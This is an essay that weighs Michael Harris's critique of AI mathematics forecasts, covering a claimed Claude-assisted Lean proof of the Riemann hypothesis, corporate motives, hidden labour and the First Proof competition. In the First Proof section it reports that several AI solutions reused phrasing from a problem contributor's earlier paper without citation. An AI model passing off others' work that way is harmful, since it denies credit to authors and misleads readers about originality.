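The blocks are a poor comparison because they would produce a proof once, by luck, while AI systems now solve open problems repeatedly. The tank is a better comparison because doing something reliably does not make a machine answerable for it. Credit and responsibility could therefore go to different parties. Intention is harder to judge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found another result along the way. Claude then volunteered to write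 a paper on its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. In a person, that would be good evidence of an intention to be an author. Harris does not say what would count as evidence in a machine.

He also thinks his own analysis of intention is beside the point, since communities decide politically who counts as an author. In particle physics, for example, the team behind a detector at Stanford decided in 1988 that every physicist in the collaboration would be an author of its physics papers, while a 1994 policy at Fermilab required twelve hours of work a week for authorship. He is right that authorship rules are conventions, so a rule against listing machines as authors is not evidence of what machines can or can't do.

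In the same post, Harris calls the industry's vision of mathematics without mathematicians "logically absurd". He says his argument relies on facts about the economic organization of human society, and he presupposes that mathematics is a human practice. The absurdity follows immediately from that presupposition, because a human practice cannot go on without humans. Harris concedes that without the presupposition, nothing about mathematics necessarily follows from the fact that people exist.

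This part of Harris's argument is the most open to the charge that it makes mathematics human by definition, so that nothing a machine did could count against it. A forecaster could also avoid the objection by predicting a machine that settles open questions better than any human, and letting Harris call that activity something other than mathematics.

The argument from understanding is stronger because evidence can bear on it, but it depends on what understanding is. In Boston Review, Harris surveys recent philosophy, including the view that understanding consists of the abilities that let someone reason successfully. A machine that proves hard theorems might well have those abilities. In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh allows for more change than Harris does. He expects mechanical reasoning to alter what mathematics is, and says mathematicians will have to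 renegotiate that among themselves and with society.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In June 2026, Harris described a nightmare proof, a million lines long, that marked "the defeat of human understanding". The proof that appeared in November was about 17 million lines long.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers *s*. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

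On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He released no paper, only Lean source code (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams (2026) judges in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof's 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code that humans have written.

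The next day, the organizations behind Lean and mathlib declared full confidence in the proof. Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. His computers compiled all 175,187 files, listed the axioms behind the main theorems and rechecked every file with Lean's kernel. A second, independently written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 declarations those theorems depend on. Neither kernel found an error, and the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

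Rubinstein also explained why the formal statements match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to a wider family of functions. A person has to judge whether they match, but can know that the theorem is true without reading the 17 million lines.

The AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis at first looked like the outcome Harris had described. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) called it basically incomprehensible. Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but he then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. He said he could not produce anything readable anyway, and guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. A version of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. It is less than 0.5% as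 long as the original, so the length of the first proof was a poor guide to how hard the argument would be to understand.

Even the short version is code, and people have had to work backwards from it to understand the mathematics. Buzzard had advised students to understand the mathematics first and formalize it afterwards. Rubinstein instead started with a formal proof he knew to be correct and, with help from Claude and two other AI systems, began writing a guide in the style of classical number theory. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long.

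The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but does not prove any of them outright. It works through the simplest case in full. A reader can see how the main parts of the argument connect, but cannot yet follow all of it without relying on Lean.

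Other mathematicians were eager to learn about the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne, a number theorist, gave a talk on it to a packed lecture theatre at Cambridge. By Harris's account of Wiles's proof, people will have understood this one when they can restate it in their own ways and use its ideas to prove something else. Two weeks after the announcement, it was too early to expect that.

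## Why Harris calls the forecasts hype

Harris also distrusts the forecasts because of who profits from them, though he does not always use the word "hype". In Silicon Reckoner in February 2026, he applied it to a scheme that he suspected of selling AI awards for a $275 nomination fee. "Don't believe the hype" is also a heading in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which he wrote with fifteen others. In Boston Review he refers instead to "industry talking points" and OpenAI's "massive public relations operation". In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), he complains that "industry PR" amplifies claims about AI and that the media repeat them uncritically.

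Harris makes four claims: that companies pursue mathematics for commercial reasons, that talk of inevitable progress hides the decisions of a few firms, that machines that appear autonomous rely on secret human labour, and that the press repeats the companies' version of events. All four could be true even if a superhuman AI mathematician arrives when forecast. Under its "hype" heading, the Declaration warns policymakers that the technology industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do, which bears more directly on whether the forecasts are accurate.

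### What companies want from mathematics

Harris writes in Boston Review that AI companies regard mathematics as the purest form of reasoning, so they think they have to "solve" it on the way to artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. They also want the prestige of winning the million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The money is less than Google spent on AI every ten minutes in 2025, but Harris thinks the prestige attracts investment.

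Szegedy himself gave the first motive in his 2019 draft. The Leiden Declaration points out that this reasoning often assumes that skill at proving theorems will carry over to other kinds of thinking.

A company's interest in a forecast is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make the forecast false. Companies also fund the work meant to make their forecasts come true. Anyone who had dismissed Szegedy's date of 2026 because of his employer would have been wrong about open problems. Nor do companies always overstate their results. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. But Claude had raised the known minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, so the announcement was still good advertising.

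Harris argues that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no commercial use. Prime numbers underlie the encryption that protects the internet, but he finds the claim that a proof would therefore have practical consequences "totally unconvincing". He writes that computers have confirmed the hypothesis far more accurately than anyone has confirmed the physical theories behind modern technology, and that this is as good as a proof for business purposes.

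Harris is probably right. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, which never makes a mistake if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. But programmers can use a randomized version that doesn't assume the hypothesis, and they can make its chance of error as small as they like. A proof would change little for them, although the methods used to find it might have uses of their own.

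Mathematical ability could still matter a great deal outside mathematics. If an AI system found a mathematical weakness in widely used encryption, for example, the discovery would have obvious practical and commercial importance, and companies would have a use for mathematics beyond training their models and winning trophies. Harris's narrower point would still stand, because finding such a weakness is a different achievement from proving the Riemann hypothesis.

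Such a discovery would also challenge Harris's claim in Boston Review that mathematics "has no trade secrets". He bases this claim on the view that only what people can freely share counts as mathematics. A company would have good reason to keep its method secret, at least until others had replaced the vulnerable encryption. Harris would then have to say either that some mathematics is secret or that the discovery was not yet mathematics.

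### Who decides what the technology does

Harris's complaint about inevitability is clearest in his criticism of Tao. In the January 2025 *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, Tao imagined software taking over pages of calculation and saw no reason this would not be achievable "as technology advances". Harris replied in Silicon Reckoner that Tao was writing as if the technology were "a self-driving tank or bulldozer". He argued that people in boardrooms and laboratories decide what to build, and that investors and government contracts keep them in business. He was frustrated to hear speakers at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 still treating AI as a "massive exogenous force", as he put it in Silicon Reckoner, rather than as the result of decisions by a few extremely rich people.

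This is a harsh reading of Tao, whose sentence was about what is possible. Harris himself quotes a lecture from July 2024 in which Tao said that private industry has "orders of magnitude more resources" than universities. Tao suggested spending public money on models small enough to run on a laboratory's own computer. Harris was disappointed that Tao did not ask how society might be organized so that academics could compete.

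Tao has since stated his forecast very carefully. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he expects that some AI tools will soon accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, "at some expense, and with some level of human supervision". He adds that if even weak versions of this prove false, mathematicians could largely carry on as before. This forecast would be hard to call hype, but it still omits who will pay for the tools or supervise them, so Harris could repeat his objection.

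Harris is right that the forecasts depend on decisions. Szegedy's forecast for 2026 would have been wrong if investors had stopped paying for larger models in 2024. But people can forecast one another's decisions, and Szegedy only needed to predict what companies would do, even if they could have chosen otherwise. To show how else society might use its resources, Harris calculates that the market value of mathematical AI ventures would pay for 200 doctorates a year, the number of places American universities lost to budget cuts in 2026, for 500 years. The comparison is striking but loose, because a company's market value is not money that anyone could spend on students.

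Harris also found out how little say an individual mathematician has. During the congress he considered stipulating that nobody may formalize his future articles, to show that people can still make decisions about the future of mathematics. Hales told him this would be irresponsible. Harris admitted that he could no more enforce such a rule than the Lenape people could enforce their treaty with William Penn, the founder of Pennsylvania. If so, AI does reach most mathematicians as an outside force, even though other people direct it.

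### Hidden labour and secrecy

In late January 2026, the company Handshake AI emailed members of Harris's department. It offered senior researchers $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read, interpret and summarize scientific papers. In Boston Review, Harris calls this a textbook case of alienated labour, because the work would belong entirely to a client whose name the experts would presumably never learn. He compares it to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people have done small online tasks for less than $2 an hour.

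Harris then asks how much of an AI system's autonomy comes from people like these. His example is Aletheia, whose theorem in algebraic geometry Google DeepMind presented as completely autonomous. Trade secrecy and non-disclosure agreements hide how the company trained it. All we know, he writes, is that 28 people signed the paper introducing the system, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), and that only a quarter of them are mathematicians.

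Neither the email nor the author list is strong evidence. Handshake wanted help with summarizing papers, which is very different from proving theorems, and the author list does not show what anonymous contractors did. Harris also conflates help with training a system and help with a particular problem. A system can work out a proof alone even if many people helped to train it, just as a mathematician can after years of being taught. Help with training affects who deserves credit and pay, but only help with the particular problem would make the claim of autonomy false.

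Harris had suggested that mathematicians were deeply involved in training the models and that companies were hiding how much. Tony Feng, the paper's first author, disputed this in a private message, which Harris published with his own commentary in Silicon Reckoner in the summer of 2026. Feng wrote that people overestimate how much of AI's mathematical ability comes from deliberate training. He said that most academics who work with AI companies only give feedback on the models or pursue side projects for fun, and that he had trained models himself without passing on any personal expertise. He thought that, to a first approximation, mathematical intelligence emerges from statistical pattern matching on a huge scale.

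Harris compared this with an explanation that a philosopher had obtained from the AI model Claude Fable. That explanation was training on large numbers of problems whose answers software can check. Harris thought the two explanations disagreed, and joked that only a philosopher-king with the power of subpoena could find out the truth. But under both explanations, hidden experts would have a smaller role than he had supposed. If software marks the answers, mathematicians do not have to, though someone may still have to write the problems. Feng is an insider and outsiders cannot check what he says, but his first-hand account is better evidence than a job offer and a list of names.

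Secrecy may also distort what the public hears from insiders. In early 2022, Harris wrote in Silicon Reckoner that he had learned indirectly of a colleague who shared his reservations about a collaboration between DeepMind and mathematicians. The colleague could not voice them publicly because of a non-disclosure agreement with a prominent Silicon Valley company. This led Harris to rule out working with Google "or its neighbors" himself. The story is second-hand and concerns only one person, but such agreements would make the public more likely to hear from satisfied collaborators than from unhappy ones.

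### The dispute over First Proof

First Proof provided a specific case for the argument about hidden help. Its organizers wanted to know whether AI could solve research problems "without an expert in the loop" (*First Proof*, 2026). In February 2026 they published ten statements they had proved, withheld the proofs, and gave anyone a week to prove the statements with AI. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reported that OpenAI's model seemed to have proved five and Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of the proofs. Together, the two systems at least partly solved eight. The best public models had solved only two in the organizers' own trials, and outside groups that linked several models together solved one more.

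Scientific American, which published Howlett's article, said the gap might have arisen because the companies had better unreleased models, better software around them, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Harris wrote in Boston Review that the organizers had criticized both companies for a lack of transparency, and DeepMind especially for "undisclosed human guidance" that broke the rules. Google's team had said there was "absolutely no human intervention", and Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) called their account *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*.

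The first round cannot settle who was right. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write that they enforced no rules about how people worked on the first-round problems, and they list the systems' autonomy as "not verified".

They designed the second round to remove this doubt. At the end of May 2026 they ran every system themselves, on their own cloud account, and allowed no human interaction once a run had started. They accepted only ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that academic teams had built on publicly available models. About thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One of these solutions used a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric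 geometry.

Aletheia did not take part, so these results do not show what happened in February, but they show that AI can solve many research problems of this kind without secret guidance. That makes Harris's suspicion less important to the forecasts. He published his essay within days of the results and did not discuss them.

The second round also revealed a kind of hidden labour that Harris could have used as evidence. Several solutions to one problem borrowed terminology, labels and phrasing from an earlier paper by the mathematician who contributed the problem, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say this would have counted as plagiarism if a human had done it. The unacknowledged work is in the published literature, where anyone can find it, so it supports Harris better than the Handshake email does.

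First Proof has accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, so anyone who rejects a forecast because of who paid for it should be wary of this test too. But the organizers barred problem contributors from working for AI companies until after September 2026, and they published the systems' logs and the referees' reports so others could check the grading.

With a formal proof, nobody has to trust the company about whether the theorem is true. Outsiders confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on their own computers. But checking a proof with a proof assistant doesn't show how much of it came from a machine, and Alpöge said he had guided the Riemann proof. Harris is right to ask for disclosure when a company claims its system worked alone.

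### The token sceptic

Harris's quarrel with *Quanta* began when the journalist Stephen Ornes called him about an article on automating mathematical reasoning. Harris recalled in Silicon Reckoner that he was afraid of becoming the "token skeptic" in yet another celebration of technology, so he made his agreement conditional on the sentence about understanding and the market. He says the magazine replaced it with a "vacuous" remark he had made in a round-table discussion, that computers would not understand in a human way. He suspects that the editors later rejected his column because it did not fit their preferred story, in which novelty mattered most and criticism of big technology companies was mild at best. In May 2025 he published another complaint in Silicon Reckoner, titled *Quanta disappoints yet again*.

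Harris can only guess at the editors' reasons, but Josef Urban, a researcher in automated theorem proving, had also become disappointed with the magazine. In a mailing-list message, *Interesting article on progress in automated reasoning*, Urban (2021) called *Quanta* gullible and an uncritical consumer of "hype" from AI companies' publicity departments. He added that some of the statements about deep learning it had been about to publish were grossly incorrect. Given his field, a dislike of mechanization can hardly explain his complaint.

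More recent coverage is mixed. When Anthropic announced its partial result in August 2026, Scientific American played down the news with the headline *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Quanta Magazine recorded a discussion, *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), of what mathematicians value about doing mathematics, which is close to the subject of the sentence Quanta had cut. Harris described one of Quanta's articles on AI as "unusually informative". In Boston Review he gives the headline of Howlett's article as an example of the media's fondness for foreboding, but Howlett had raised the possibility of undisclosed human help three months before Harris did. A few articles cannot show how common uncritical reporting is, but they do show that journalists sometimes ask the questions Harris wants asked.

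### What Harris proposes instead

Harris wants mathematicians to use AI, if they use it at all, without depending on the companies that sell it. His main example is the small neural network that Lanard and Mínguez ran on a laptop. They were studying a duality that other mathematicians had defined abstractly, and they wanted an explicit way to calculate it. They trained the network on a database of examples they had built, then used the patterns it revealed to form conjectures, which led them to an algorithm.

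Harris found more examples on the number theorist Seewoo Lee's list of papers that used AI for mathematical discovery. In February 2026, when the list had 100 entries, Harris estimated in Silicon Reckoner that fewer than half had involved industry. He also mentions Tristan Buckmaster, who told a workshop that his latest joint work on the equations of fluid dynamics had needed only what his university could provide.

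These projects are good evidence that trillion-dollar companies are not the only ones that can bring AI into mathematics. They don't refute Szegedy, because a network that helps people notice a pattern does a different job from a system that finds and proves theorems. They also depend partly on the industry, since Lanard and Mínguez used PyTorch, a free software library that researchers at Facebook originally developed.

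The Leiden Declaration is Harris's more political answer. It grew out of a workshop of about sixty people in September 2025, and a working group of sixteen, including Harris, spent eight months writing it. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, but does not call for a ban on AI. It also asks them to consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would do, even if it delayed the result. It calls for public laboratories financially independent of industry, and for companies to let their mathematical collaborators speak openly about corporate policy.

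The working group also objected to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, before other mathematicians could evaluate them. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in much the same way, but the Lean community confirmed it the next day, far faster than a journal could have. The objection is still reasonable when there is no formal proof, and even a formal proof does not show whether its makers credited earlier work.

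More than 2,100 people had signed the Declaration by 11 June 2026 and more than 3,300 by the end of July, including Tao and the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and the Edinburgh Mathematical Society called it "timely and important". Gowers and Hales had not signed, mainly because of its clause on authorship, though Gowers thought the Declaration made a positive contribution. Christoph Sorger, the Union's secretary general, wrote in a column quoted by Gizmodo that he did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

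By the end of July no signatory had listed Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation, and DeepMind was listed only as the second affiliation of one of the Declaration's authors. Harris concluded in Silicon Reckoner that the technology industry was hostile to the Declaration. That may be true of the companies, but their employees could have had other reasons for not signing, including the kind of confidentiality rules he had complained about in 2022. Several people from the startup AxiomMath did sign, as did one from Harmonic.

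The signatures are also weak evidence of whether the forecasts are right. Harris describes signing as a political decision that expresses the signer's values, and the Declaration allows that AI "may already have initiated a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics. Someone who expected a superhuman AI mathematician within the year could have signed it for that reason.
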